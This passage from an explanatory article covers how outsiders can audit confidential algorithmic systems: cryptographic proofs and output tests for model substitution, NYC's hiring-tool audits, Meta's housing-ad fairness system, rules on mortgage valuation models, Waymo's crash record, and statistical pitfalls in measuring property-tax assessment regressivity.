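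The two new systems are fast, but both also have limitations. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the most likely next one. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, but each proof leaks a little information about the model, and after roughly 20,000 proofs someone could reconstruct the weights.

Both systems also replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary computer arithmetic can give slightly different results on different machines. According to Solberg, Sable's version of Qwen2.5 has the same most likely next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time. FlashProve's version differs from its original 6.8 percent of the time on one set of texts and 9.4 percent on another. Unless the company serves customers the whole-number version, its proofs are about a similar model, not the one customers use.

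*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes leaving the original model unchanged and checking random parts of its computation, allowing for rounding. But under the default settings, the guarantee applies only if at least half of the computation or half of the generated tokens break the rules. An auditor can choose a stricter threshold, but lowering it from a half to a tenth makes the proof take between six and seven times as much work.

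Proofs of training are further behind. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training takes far more computation than producing an output and often involves randomness. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports times of 15.7 to 130.6 seconds for language models of 0.125 to 13 billion parameters, but those are for a single check on 512 tokens, and training uses vastly more text. For now, the photographer could get her answer about a small image model but probably not about a leading one.

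### Testing for a substituted model from its outputs

A proof requires the company's cooperation. Without it, a customer who has her own copy of the model she is paying for can still compare outputs. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this comparison as a two-sample test. The customer sends the same prompts to the service and to her copy, then tests whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

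She first needs a measure of how similar two answers are, such as the share of positions at which they have the same character. The distance between the sets, known as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is then:

MMD² = average similarity within the service's answers + average similarity within the copy's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

Suppose the three averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55. The squared distance is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55, or 0.12. To find out whether that is large, she mixes all the answers, splits them at random into two new sets and calculates the squared distance again. If she does this 1,000 times and gets 0.12 or more 12 times, the p-value is 0.012, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

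The test is weak against subtle changes. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) tried it on smaller models that a provider had compressed to save money. The chance of detection stayed below 20 percent and was usually close to 5 percent, the test's false alarm rate. Partial substitution is also hard to detect. If a provider uses a different model for one request in ten, the squared distance is a hundredth of what full substitution would produce.

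It can also lead auditors who ignore software differences to accuse honest providers of substituting models. The same study found large distances between copies of one model, even from a reputable provider, because companies run models with different software.

Later tests try to deal with these problems. *DiFR* (2025) describes one in which the customer takes only one answer per prompt from the service and typically 100 from her own copy of the model, then ranks the service's answer among them by the copy's probabilities. If the models are the same, the ranks should be spread evenly. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the named model however the provider had set it up. Its false alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on 26 honest services. When a provider substituted another model for 10 percent of requests, the test had at least a 69 percent chance of detecting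 it in 13 of 16 settings. Competing tests that allowed for the same honest variation detected nothing from 200 requests.

All of these tests depend on a trusted copy, which customers of closed models don't have. They can only compare this month's answers with last month's, which would reveal a change but not whether the original model was the one they had paid for.

Auditing a valuation model is easier, because the same house should get the same value every time. If an auditor could query the model, a single mismatch between its value for a house and the value on the tax roll would prove that something other than that model had set the tax roll value.

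### Inspection in a secure setting

Without cryptography, an inspector could instead work in the secure room that Casper and colleagues suggested and leave with only the agreed findings. If the company had published a commitment, the inspector could also hash the file in the room and confirm that it matched. Cook County's 2018 study came close to this arrangement.

Waiwitlikhit and colleagues doubt that inspection is often practical. The inspector has to see the trade secrets, needs expensive expertise and strong security, and must be someone both sides trust, and in many cases no such person exists. But an inspector can follow up on something unexpected, while a proof covers only what someone thought to ask about. The analysts in Cook County discovered how crudely the county had recorded construction quality, and it's hard to imagine anyone asking in advance for a proof of that.

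Sealed hardware can do part of the inspector's job. Some chips can run a program that even the machine's owner can't interfere with, then sign a statement of exactly what they ran. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes safety audits that use such chips to let outsiders confirm which model the auditors tested, under what conditions, and that nobody altered the results. Song objects that this only moves the trust to the chip's manufacturer.

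That tradeoff may be acceptable when the volume is high. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge audits for occasional checks where nobody wants to rely on a third party, and sampling or sealed hardware for a constant stream of decisions.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that a model produced an output doesn't show that the output is accurate. If a clerk types in the wrong floor area, the vendor can still prove that its model calculated the resulting value, and the homeowner will get the wrong bill. The proof also doesn't cover changes made after the model runs. Cook County's staff changed most of the model's values by hand, so proofs about the model would have covered few of the values that reached taxpayers.

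A vendor could also prove that its committed model has a median ratio of 1.00 and a COD of 8 percent on a list of 1,000 sales. But the proof would take the sale prices as given, including any from unscreened sales between relatives. The choice of test data matters just as much. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) showed that a model with a valid certificate of over 99 percent accuracy could score below 30 percent on fresh data, and concluded that auditors must use test data independent of the model. Sales that close after the vendor publishes its commitment would meet that condition, but they would include only the homes that happened to sell.

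## What outcome audits of confidential AI systems have shown in practice

Regulators in the United States already judge confidential AI systems by their results, without waiting for cryptographic proofs to become practical. These systems screen job applicants, choose who sees housing ads, value homes for mortgages and drive cars. Audits of them are harder to interpret than a ratio study, because most have no benchmark equivalent to the sale price.

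### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that scores or recommends candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and information about the audit is public. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* explains that, under the city's rules, the auditor works with historical data from the tool's use.

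The main result is an impact ratio for each race and gender category. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines it as the rate at which the tool selects people in that category, compared with the rate for the category it selects most often:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for jobs at a company, and its tool recommends 120 of the men and 72 of the women. The selection rates are 30 percent for men and 24 percent for women. Dividing each rate by the higher one gives impact ratios of 1.00 for men and 0.80 for women. The law sets no minimum ratio, but the commonly used four-fifths rule in federal guidelines treats a ratio below 0.80 as a sign of possible discrimination. This tool just meets that threshold.

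The impact ratio doesn't show whether the tool picked the right people. Suppose exactly 120 of the 400 men and 72 of the 300 women could do the job well. A perfect tool would recommend those 192 people and get an impact ratio of 0.80 for women. A lottery that drew 30 percent of each group would get 1.00, although only about 58 of the 210 people it picked could do the job well.

The employer or its vendor holds the records, and under the rules the auditor decides how to get access to the tool and what evidence to collect. In some circumstances the data can come from other employers that use the same tool. An employer whose own applicants fare badly could then publish a reassuring ratio based mostly on other employers' applicants. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe building software to automate these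 audits and report that data reliability was one of the problems they met.

Most employers seem to have published nothing. Only 19 audits linked to the law appeared in its first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. In *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 155 students checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the required notices to applicants.

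An employer with no audit on its website isn't necessarily breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. It may not use such a tool at all, or it may have decided that its tool isn't covered. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". In property tax, by contrast, a county can't keep its assessments off the tax roll by deciding that the law doesn't apply to them.

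In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144. The review covered July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Among 32 companies, the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026) and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews.

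The gap between 17 and one suggests that the department could have found far more with the evidence it had. Closer reviews would still miss some employers, because an inspector who looks only at employers' websites can't find a tool that the sites don't mention. In a newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the Comptroller's office said the department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI or didn't post an audit.

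The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city agreed to adopt most of them. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) was still warning employers about the audit, citing it as one sign that state and local regulators were stepping up their efforts. The city has also passed *Local Law No. 25* (New York City Council, 2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

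### Housing ads on Meta's platforms

The US government sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that the algorithms that decide who sees its housing ads discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics that the Fair Housing Act protects. Meta denied wrongdoing but settled. According to the Justice Department's page on the case, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum at the time, and developed a Variance Reduction System to even out who sees the ads.

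Variance here measures how far an ad's actual audience differs from its eligible audience. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all the ad views, or impressions, that those people had during the 30 days. Its delivery ratio is its share of the views of the ad in question. Then

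variance = ½ × sum over all groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose women had 55 percent of the eligible audience's views and men had 45 percent, but women got 62 percent of an apartment ad's views and men got 38 percent. Each share differs by 7 percentage points, so the variance is half of 14, or 7 percent. Meta would have to move 7 percent of the ad's views from women to men to match the eligible audience. The system does this by changing the ad's bids in the automatic auctions that decide which ad each user sees.

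The settlement required variance to be low for a minimum share of housing ads, and it counted sex and race separately. Every four months Meta reported its results to an outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these figures for ads that finished running between May and August 2024:

| Requirement | Ads with at least 300 views: target | Result | Ads with more than 1,000 views: target | Result |
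|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance by sex of 10% or less | 90.2% of ads | 93.7% | 91.7% of ads | 95.1% |
| Variance by sex of 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Variance by race of 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Variance by race of 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and the reviewer's calculations matched Meta's exactly. But the reviewer worked from Meta's own totals for each ad and had no records of individual users, so it could check Meta's arithmetic but not the totals themselves. Meta also proposed the reviewer and paid for its work, though the Justice Department had to consent to the choice.

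The reviewer tested Meta's method by inventing 10 million users and 10,000 ads, having Meta process them, and comparing the output with its own calculations. One weakness was Meta's use of a sample of about 6,000 users to estimate each eligible audience. In the invented data, this lowered the share of ads within 5 percent on race from 53.5 percent to 52.9, which worked slightly against Meta. The reviewer then recalculated the real results, counting every ad with a very small sample or inconsistent totals as a failure. The result closest to its target, the share of ads within 10 percent on race, fell only from 83.8 percent to 83.0. With these checks, the reviewer could detect a faulty method but not false totals.

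Meta doesn't record its users' race, so it infers race from surnames and zip codes. It assigns a user to a racial group if the estimated probability that they belong to it is at least 50 percent. Guidehouse found that the results were sensitive to this cutoff, but accepted it because researchers and regulators commonly use it.

### What Meta's targets left out

The settlement counted an ad's views, not the number of people who saw it. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman could have a variance of zero. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) adds that the system deals only with race and gender, although the government's complaint also alleged discrimination by religion, disability, family status and national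 origin.

The targets also counted every ad equally, however many people saw it. Because 81 percent of the larger ads had to be within 10 percent on race, Meta could ignore the other 19 percent. Imana and colleagues examined about 33,000 political ads and found that the largest 19 percent had 79 percent of all the views. They say the settlement would have allowed Meta to neglect its largest housing ads, but they don't claim that it did. The reviewer had the number of views for each ad, so it could have checked by weighting ads by views, much as a weighted mean ratio gives more weight to expensive houses.

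Imana and colleagues also tested the system from outside, using the query access that anyone can get by buying an ad. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads at $20 each for 24 hours and declared one ad in each pair to be for housing, which turns the system on. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. In 15 of those pairs, the system brought the variance below 5 percent.

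This result is partly circular. Only Meta knew the eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that ran with the system on. That assumes the system hits its target on average. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the system makes delivery more consistent, but weaker evidence that its target is the right mix of people.

The experiment also measured cost and the number of people reached, which the reviewer had no data on. Turning the system on reduced the number of people who saw an ad by 9.8 percent on average, and raised the cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12 percent. The researchers looked more closely at six pairs of ads for a hair product that Meta's algorithms tended to show to Black women. In four pairs, both groups saw the ad less when the system was on. Meta could thus move closer to its targets without showing the ad to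 more people in any group. The researchers found that dividing an advertiser's budget between groups would reach more people in every group, at a lower cost than Meta's system.

Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that the reviewer had verified the first results. It later extended the system voluntarily to ads for jobs and credit, where no court had set targets. Imana and colleagues tested this extension by declaring the hair-product ad under different categories. The ad reached an audience that was 43 to 44 percent Black when declared as a housing ad. It reached one that was 55 to 60 percent Black when declared as a job or credit ad, close to the 60 to 65 percent they found with the system off.

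Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. The Justice Department last updated its case page in January 2025, and the page lists no reviewer's report after the fifth, so it gives no results for the last 22 months of the settlement. *Into the Unknown*, a May 2026 paper on ad delivery, describes the system as still running. It is unclear whether Meta has kept it at full strength since June, when its obligation to meet the targets was due to lapse, and the results for job and credit ads are a reason for doubt. Outside researchers could find out by repeating the $20 experiments.

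### Home values in mortgage lending

Mortgage lenders increasingly use automated valuation models (AVMs) to estimate what a home is worth as security for a loan. An overestimate can make the loan look safer than it is. If a model values a house at $375,000, a $300,000 loan appears to be 80 percent of the house's value. If the house is really worth $330,000, the loan is 91 percent of its value, and the lender could lose money if the borrower stops paying and prices fall.

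Since October 1, 2025, a rule from six federal agencies has required lenders, and the firms that turn mortgages into securities, to control the quality of the AVMs they use. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality control standards*, their procedures must aim to do five things:

1. Make sure that the estimates deserve a high level of confidence.
2. Guard against anyone manipulating the data.
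3. Avoid conflicts of interest where possible.
4. Include tests and reviews of random samples.
5. Comply with discrimination law.

These duties stay with the lender even when a vendor owns the model. *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (Federal Register, 2024) records that some commenters wanted the rule to apply to vendors, because lenders have no control over how vendors build the models. The agencies replied that the underlying law applies to lenders and issuers of securities, and that lenders should be able to get the help they need from their vendors.

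The rule doesn't specify a sample size, accuracy measure or pass mark. Lenders choose their own according to their size and the risks involved, so two lenders could test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. Some commenters proposed a body to set common standards and an independent organization to test the models. The agencies agreed that both could be useful but didn't set them up.

A lender that can't see inside a vendor's model could still run a ratio study on a random sample of the homes the model had valued. It could also compare ratios between neighborhoods to look for discrimination. Uniformity matters even more in lending than in property tax, because a few loans on badly overvalued homes can cost the lender money even if the median ratio is 1.00, and the undervalued homes don't offset those losses.

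The sale price is easy to get when the borrower is buying the home. When an owner refinances, there is no sale, so the lender has to use an appraisal, which is another estimate. Even with a sale price, the test can overstate a model's accuracy if the home's listing price was already in the model's data.

The rule doesn't require lenders to publish their results, so outsiders can't compare vendors the way Chicago magazine compared counties. The state can audit a house's tax value in public while only the lender has tested its mortgage value. The rule also doesn't cover uses such as monitoring loans that a bank has already made. The agencies gave the example of a lender using a computerized tax assessment model to check an earlier valuation.

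### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, keeps its driving software confidential, but it can count its cars' crashes. It analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

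Waymo's comparison of its cars with human drivers measures injuries, which are real outcomes, over a large sample of 270 million miles. But nobody can observe how a human would have driven any particular trip, so the reference value is an estimated injury rate for a group of human drivers, and it depends on which drivers count as comparable. If the human figures came from more dangerous streets than the ones Waymo uses, its cars would look safer than they are. Another limitation is that Waymo did the analysis itself.

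On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept running its cars on city streets.

Waymo says that these incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, they don't affect the 82 percent figure, which compares only injury crashes, no matter how many closures its cars drove into. An average over all roads can also hide poor performance on one kind of road, and fatal crashes are so rare that even 270 million miles provide little data on them. The crash record and the freeway ban are compatible, because a car can be much safer than a human driver in ordinary traffic and still fail to recognize a closed road. California had good reason to act before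 anyone was injured.

### Equal rates and true values

A ratio study compares two values for the same house. Only the mortgage rule makes a similar comparison possible:

| System | What the audit compares | Is there a reference value for each case? | Who sets the pass mark? | Who supplies the system's data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property assessment | Assessed value and sale price | Yes, if the home sold | Usually the state | The county |
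| Hiring tools in New York | Selection rates of different groups | No | Nobody | The employer or vendor |
| Meta's housing ads | Each group's share of ad views and its share of the eligible audience's views | No | The settlement | Meta |
| Mortgage AVMs | Estimated value and sale price or appraisal | Yes, though it may be an appraisal | The lender | The lender or vendor |
| Waymo's cars | Injury crashes per mile and the estimated human rate | No | Nobody | Waymo |

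An impact ratio for property tax would compare the assessed values of two neighborhoods without using sale prices. Suppose the average assessment in the invented county is $200,000 south of the river and $300,000 north of it. The ratio is 0.67, either because the county undervalues southern homes or because they are worth less. With sale prices, the resident could tell which. In hiring, she would need to know how well each applicant would have done the job, which nobody knows about rejected applicants. A low impact ratio is a good reason to investigate a hiring tool, but it doesn't prove that the tool is unfair.

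Equal rates are a more suitable measure for housing ads, because an apartment ad has no correct viewer in the way that a house has a correct value, and because the government's complaint was about who got the chance to see the ads. In an audit of equal rates, the number of people who saw an ad matters more than the number of views.

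## Whether there is a true value to compare with

Unlike auditors of hiring tools, auditors of property assessments have a reference value for every home that sells. But a sale price also depends on who was bargaining. *Reassessing the Property Tax* (Berry, 2021) gives the example of two identical neighboring houses, each worth $100,000. One seller negotiates well and gets $105,000, while the other gets $95,000. If the assessor correctly values both at $100,000, the ratios of assessed value to sale price are 0.95 and 1.05, and the assessor seems to favor the owner of the house that sold for more.

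### How a perfect assessor can look regressive

The same thing happens across a whole county. Logarithms make it easier to see, because they turn a ratio into a difference:

log price = log value + noise

Let V be the variance of the log values (the square of their standard deviation) and U the variance of the noise, and suppose that the noise has nothing to do with value. A perfect assessor's log ratio is the log value minus the log price, which is just the noise with its sign reversed. To look for regressivity, the auditor fits a line relating log ratios to log prices. Its slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the log prices. The noise enters both with opposite signs, so the covariance is −U and

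slope = −U ÷ (V + U)

Suppose log values have a standard deviation of 0.5, so that about two-thirds of homes are worth between 61 and 165 percent of the typical home, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, or about 15 percent. Then V is 0.25, U is 0.0225 and the slope is −0.083. When the price doubles, the ratio falls by almost 6 percent, even though the assessor has made no mistakes. Collecting more sales would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong slope.

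The auditor could use assessed values in place of prices to decide which homes are expensive. But real assessors make random errors too. If these have variance E, the slope becomes E ÷ (V + E), which makes a fair assessor look progressive. The PRB and VEI use a half-and-half proxy. If the auditor averages the logarithms of price and assessed value, the slope is

slope = ½(E − U) ÷ (V + ¼(E + U))

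This is zero only if E equals U, so that assessments and prices are equally noisy. The actual measures use averages of dollar amounts, which gives nearly the same result.

The table applies these formulas to four assessors in the same market. The last assessor makes no random errors but doesn't know about features that buyers can see, such as a new kitchen, so the estimates fall closer to the middle of the price range.

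| Assessor | True slope | Slope against sale price | Slope against assessed value | Slope against the half-and-half proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | −0.083 | 0 | −0.044 |
| Random errors of 15% | 0 | −0.083 | 0.083 | 0 |
| Random errors of 25% | 0 | −0.083 | 0.200 | 0.074 |
| Can't see features that change values by about 20% | −0.160 | −0.229 | 0 | −0.139 |

The proxy makes the erratic assessor in the third row look progressive, which may have happened with IAAO's 54 sales. Assessed values do worse in the last row, where they completely hide a real bias against owners of cheap homes.

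The perfect assessor and the uninformed one are hard to tell apart because in both cases the price equals the assessed value plus a gap unrelated to that value. The assessor is perfect if the gap comes from bargaining luck, but if it comes from kitchens and leaking roofs, the county is overtaxing cheap homes. The resident of the invented county can measure the gap from her 1,000 pairs, but she needs other evidence to learn its cause.

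### What noise does to the COD

Price noise also raises the COD. When errors follow a bell curve, their average size is about 0.8 times their standard deviation, so price noise with a standard deviation of 10 percent gives even a perfect assessor a COD of about 8.

If the assessor's errors and the price noise are independent, their variances add up. A COD of 15 corresponds to a combined standard deviation of about 19 percent. If price noise is 10 percent, the assessor's errors would have a standard deviation of about 16 percent, and a COD based on true values would be just under 13. The correction is modest for a poor assessor but large for a good one. An assessor with a COD of 9 is very accurate if the market has 10 percent noise, but may have much to improve if the market consists of identical new condominiums.

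Arapahoe County's COD of 1.91 would mean a combined standard deviation of only 2.4 percent, which is further reason to suspect that the county's assessed values contain some of the same noise as the prices.

### Is the national pattern real?

Berry looked for regressivity in 26 million home sales from about 2,600 counties, leaving out California because it reassesses homes when they sell. Within a county and year, the slope of the log ratio against the log price was −0.34, so the ratio falls about 21 percent when the price doubles (the paper gives 34 percent, which misreads the slope). Homes in the cheapest tenth had ratios about twice as high as those in the most expensive tenth.

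Because this slope uses sale prices, noise must explain some of it. Berry tried to find out how much in three ways.

One test was to simulate perfect assessments. He took each home's assessed value as the truth, added random noise to create an artificial price, and measured the slope. Doubling the noise from 5 to 10 percent quadrupled the slope from −0.005 to −0.02, as the formula predicts when noise is small. To match the real slope, he needed noise of 35 to 40 percent, which he considers implausible. In the average county, assessed values explained only 46 percent of the variation in actual prices, while in the simulation they explained 90 percent even with 20 percent noise.

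Another was to replace the sale price with information about the neighborhood. Bargaining luck in one sale can't depend on the typical home value in a census tract, a small area for which the government publishes statistics. In Chicago, where the law sets assessments at 10 percent of market value, the average ratio was about 16 percent for the tenth of homes in the cheapest tracts and 8.5 percent for the tenth in the most expensive. Across the country, the slope against values predicted from census data was −0.11, much flatter than −0.34. But this measure leaves out any unfairness between neighbors in the same tract.

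The third test used 1.7 million homes that sold twice, at least three years apart. The first price predicted the second much better than the assessed value did. If the gap between price and assessed value at the first sale were only luck, it wouldn't help predict the second price, so some of it must be lasting information about the house that the assessor missed. This is the evidence the resident needs to tell a perfect assessor from an uninformed one, although it doesn't show how much of the gap is noise.

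Amornsiripanitch, in *Why Are Residential Property Tax Rates Regressive?*, used similar data and concluded that about three-quarters of the apparent regressivity comes from noise. He compared single-family homes taxed at the same rate for the same services and found a slope of −0.323. He then used an instrumental variable, a stand-in related to a home's value but not to the luck in its sale. For each home, he used the average price of homes in other parts of the same tract, and the slope shrank to −0.079.

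That estimate probably overstates the role of noise. Noise could explain the whole difference only if its standard deviation were about 60 percent of that of the homes' real values. Using the prices of homes several streets away removes the effect of a house's bargaining luck, but it also removes real differences between neighbors, such as a new kitchen. His −0.079 is close to Berry's −0.11, which also comes from neighborhoods. The two economists agree fairly well that assessments are regressive between neighborhoods, but they disagree about whether the rest is luck or missing information. The repeat sales suggest that at least part of it is missing information.

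It is less certain how common the problem is. Among the 1,749 counties with at least 1,000 sales, Berry found a negative slope in 97 percent when he used sale prices but in only 68 percent when he used neighborhood values. On the second measure, 172 counties were significantly progressive. He expects the true share of regressive places is between the two. *Assessment Regressivity and the Homestead Exemption* (McMillen and Singh, 2026) reports that 92.3 percent of 9,091 municipalities were at least somewhat regressive. With a threshold that low, a little price noise could cause a fair municipality to be counted as regressive.

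### A second look at Suffolk County

Berry's project also published a report on each county, which local experts could check. *Comparative measures of property tax equity in Suffolk County, Massachusetts* (Rakow, 2023) repeated the analysis for the county that includes Boston, using the state's own data for 2017. Rakow also found that cheaper homes had higher ratios, but the difference was smaller.

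His explanation for the gap is that Berry's report appears to have matched sales with assessments from the wrong year. In a changing market, this can distort the ratios, and the distortion will look like regressivity if the prices of expensive homes have risen faster. Unlike price noise, this error in the reference value wouldn't average out over many sales.

Rakow also says the report seems to have left out homestead exemptions, which remove a fixed amount from the taxable value of an owner's main home. A fixed amount is a larger share of a cheap home's value, and in Suffolk County the exemptions made the tax progressive overall. The exemptions affect who bears the tax, but they don't make the assessments accurate. The owner of an overvalued cheap home still pays more than the law intended, and a landlord or tenant may get no help from an exemption meant for owners who live in their homes.

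Better assessment practice might not remove the problem either. In *How Homestead Exemptions Can Counteract Regressivity in Property Tax Assessments*, Rakow (2024) uses Boston as an example of a city where regressivity can appear even though the assessor follows sound practices.

### Which measures hold up

*Measures of Vertical Inequality in Assessments* (McMillen and Singh, 2022) calls regression-based measures seriously flawed because they tend to show regressivity even where there is none. McMillen and Singh would keep the price-related differential (PRD) and add measures that compare the whole distribution of assessments with that of prices. One is the Gini coefficient, which ranges from 0, when all homes have the same value, to 1, when one home has all the value. If assessments have a lower Gini coefficient than prices, the assessor has probably undervalued expensive homes or overvalued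 cheap ones.

This comparison has the same weakness, because noise spreads prices out. For the perfect assessor in the table, the Gini coefficient would be 0.276 for assessments and 0.288 for prices, assuming that log values and noise follow bell curves. IAAO describes a modified version that also ranks homes by price. The perfect assessor would score 0.92 on it, below the 0.95 to 1.05 that some analysts consider the best range in uniform markets.

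The PRD does better in this example. Under the same assumptions, price noise raises it to e^U, or 1.023, for any assessor whose errors are random, and the errors themselves do not affect it. The first three assessors in the table would therefore stay within the limit of 1.03, and the uninformed one would exceed it at 1.06. A perfect assessor would fail only if price noise reached about 17 percent. These results apply to a very large sample. In a small one, a few expensive sales can still dominate the PRD.

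*A review of vertical equity measures in property assessments* (IAAO Statistical Tools and Measures Task Force, 2023) compared the measures on simulated data, where the true relationship between assessments and values was known. It found that the PRB keeps some bias, though probably less than a regression on sale prices. It didn't recommend any single test, partly because the tests make different assumptions about noise, and advised auditors to report several. That is sensible only if the auditor knows the direction of each test's bias, because tests that all rank homes by sale price can share a bias and so agree on a wrong result.

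Noise may also vary with price, which the formulas above ignore. *Assessment Regressivity* (McMillen, 2011) found that ratios in Chicago were widely scattered among very cheap homes and much less so between about $250,000 and $800,000. Most of the city's regressivity was also among the cheap homes. McMillen recommends quantile regression, which fits separate lines to the low, middle and high ratios at each price. An auditor could use it to see that some owners of $50,000 homes face extremely high assessments even where the average ratio looks acceptable.

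### When nothing has sold

Hospitals rarely sell, and a rural county may have only a few commercial sales a year. Where sales are scarce, the auditor needs another estimate of value, from either an appraiser or a second valuation model. IAAO wants the appraisers to work without knowing the assessor's figures, which could influence their estimates. It recommends including some recently sold properties to check the appraisers' methods. The assessor should also have a chance to dispute the results.

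Appraisals cost more than sale prices, but the auditor can choose a random sample of properties and pay for two appraisals of each. The second appraisal solves much of the noise problem. If the two appraisers work independently, the auditor can use one appraisal to decide which properties are expensive and the other to calculate the ratios. Because the appraisers' errors are unrelated, they don't create a false pattern between price and ratio. For the first three assessors in the table, the slope would be zero, as it should be. For the uninformed one, it would be −0.147, close to the true −0.160. The auditor can also estimate the appraisers' errors from how much they disagree. If their figures typically differ by 21 percent, each has errors of about 15 percent.

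The method fails if the two opinions aren't independent, which is the main danger in using a second model. Suppose the assessor's model and the auditor's model both have random errors of 15 percent. Against true values, the assessor's COD would be 12. If the two models' errors are unrelated, the audit will give a COD of 17, which is unfair to the assessor. If the errors mostly coincide, with a correlation of 0.8, it will give a COD of about 8. Two models that both lack information about kitchens will overvalue the same houses with plain kitchens, so the ratios for those houses will be close to 1.00.

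IAAO advises using a second model with a different statistical approach. But a neural network and a regression trained on the same poor records will still share the errors in those records, so different data would probably help more than a different method.

### What the Supreme Court decided about railroads

Railroad assessments are an example of what can go wrong when the audited party supplies the reference value. According to IAAO, a railroad can get relief under the 4-R Act if its ratio of assessed to true market value is at least 5 percent higher than the ratio for other commercial and industrial property. But a railroad's tracks in one state have no sale price to look up, so someone has to estimate their market value.

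Suppose a state estimates that a railroad's property is worth $1 billion and assesses it at $400 million, the same 40 percent ratio it uses for other businesses. If the property is really worth $800 million, the railroad's ratio is 50 percent, a quarter higher than everyone else's. A court that had to accept the state's estimate would calculate 40 percent and find nothing wrong.

In *CSX Transportation v. Georgia State Board of Equalization* (2007), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that railroads could challenge a state's choice of valuation methods. Georgia had argued that they could challenge only how it applied those methods. The Act requires courts to compare assessments with true market value, and the justices reasoned that a court can't determine that value if it isn't allowed to question the method behind the estimate.

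O'Neil argues that auditors can ignore how a system works. They may be able to ignore how it produced the value they are assessing, but when the reference value is also an estimate, they have to examine how that estimate was made.

### Officials, algorithms and professional valuations in Dakar

An experiment in Senegal relied entirely on professional valuations, because owners in Dakar rarely report sales and most rental agreements are informal. *Discretion versus algorithms* (Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr, 2026), a working paper from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, describes how the government randomly assigned 94 neighborhoods to two ways of estimating the yearly rent on which it bases the property tax. Officials used their own judgment in half of the neighborhoods, while in the other half an algorithm used satellite measurements and 18 features that officials recorded from the street.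 The researchers also tested a simpler algorithm that used location and building size and needed no data from officials.

They compared the results with valuations of 2,289 properties by licensed real estate assessors, whose daily fee was ten times what the officials earned. For the dispersion, they measured each property's tax as a share of its professional valuation:

| Method | Average error compared with officials | Dispersion of tax rates | Median ratio, cheapest fifth | Median ratio, most expensive fifth |
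|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' judgment | | 143% | 0.83 | 0.23 |
| Algorithm with officials' data | 45% lower | 60% | 1.23 | Near 1 |
| Algorithm without officials' data | 56% lower | 46% | 1.24 | Near 1 |

The simpler algorithm did better because officials often recorded features incorrectly. The officials' own low valuations seem to have come from ignorance rather than bribery, since they also undervalued expensive properties when they saw only photographs and had nothing to gain.

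Only one professional valued each property, so Knebelmann and colleagues couldn't measure how much two professionals would have disagreed. For fully rented properties, the professional valuations had a correlation of 0.74 with the values in the government's census, so one or both may contain considerable noise.

A more serious concern is that the algorithms were trained on valuations by the same group of professionals. The researchers repeated the comparison on properties kept out of the training data, and the results hardly changed, so the algorithms had not merely memorized the answers. They could still have learned the professionals' errors. If the professionals tended to overvalue a certain neighborhood, the algorithms would have learned to do the same, and they would have scored better in the comparison than an official who got the value right. The professionals also saw the properties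 only from outside, so neither their valuations nor the algorithms' could account for the interiors.

Training the algorithms on values from surveys of owners and tenants addresses part of this concern. These versions were much less precise but still outperformed the officials, although the advantage was statistically significant only for the median error. The test still measured error against the professionals' values.

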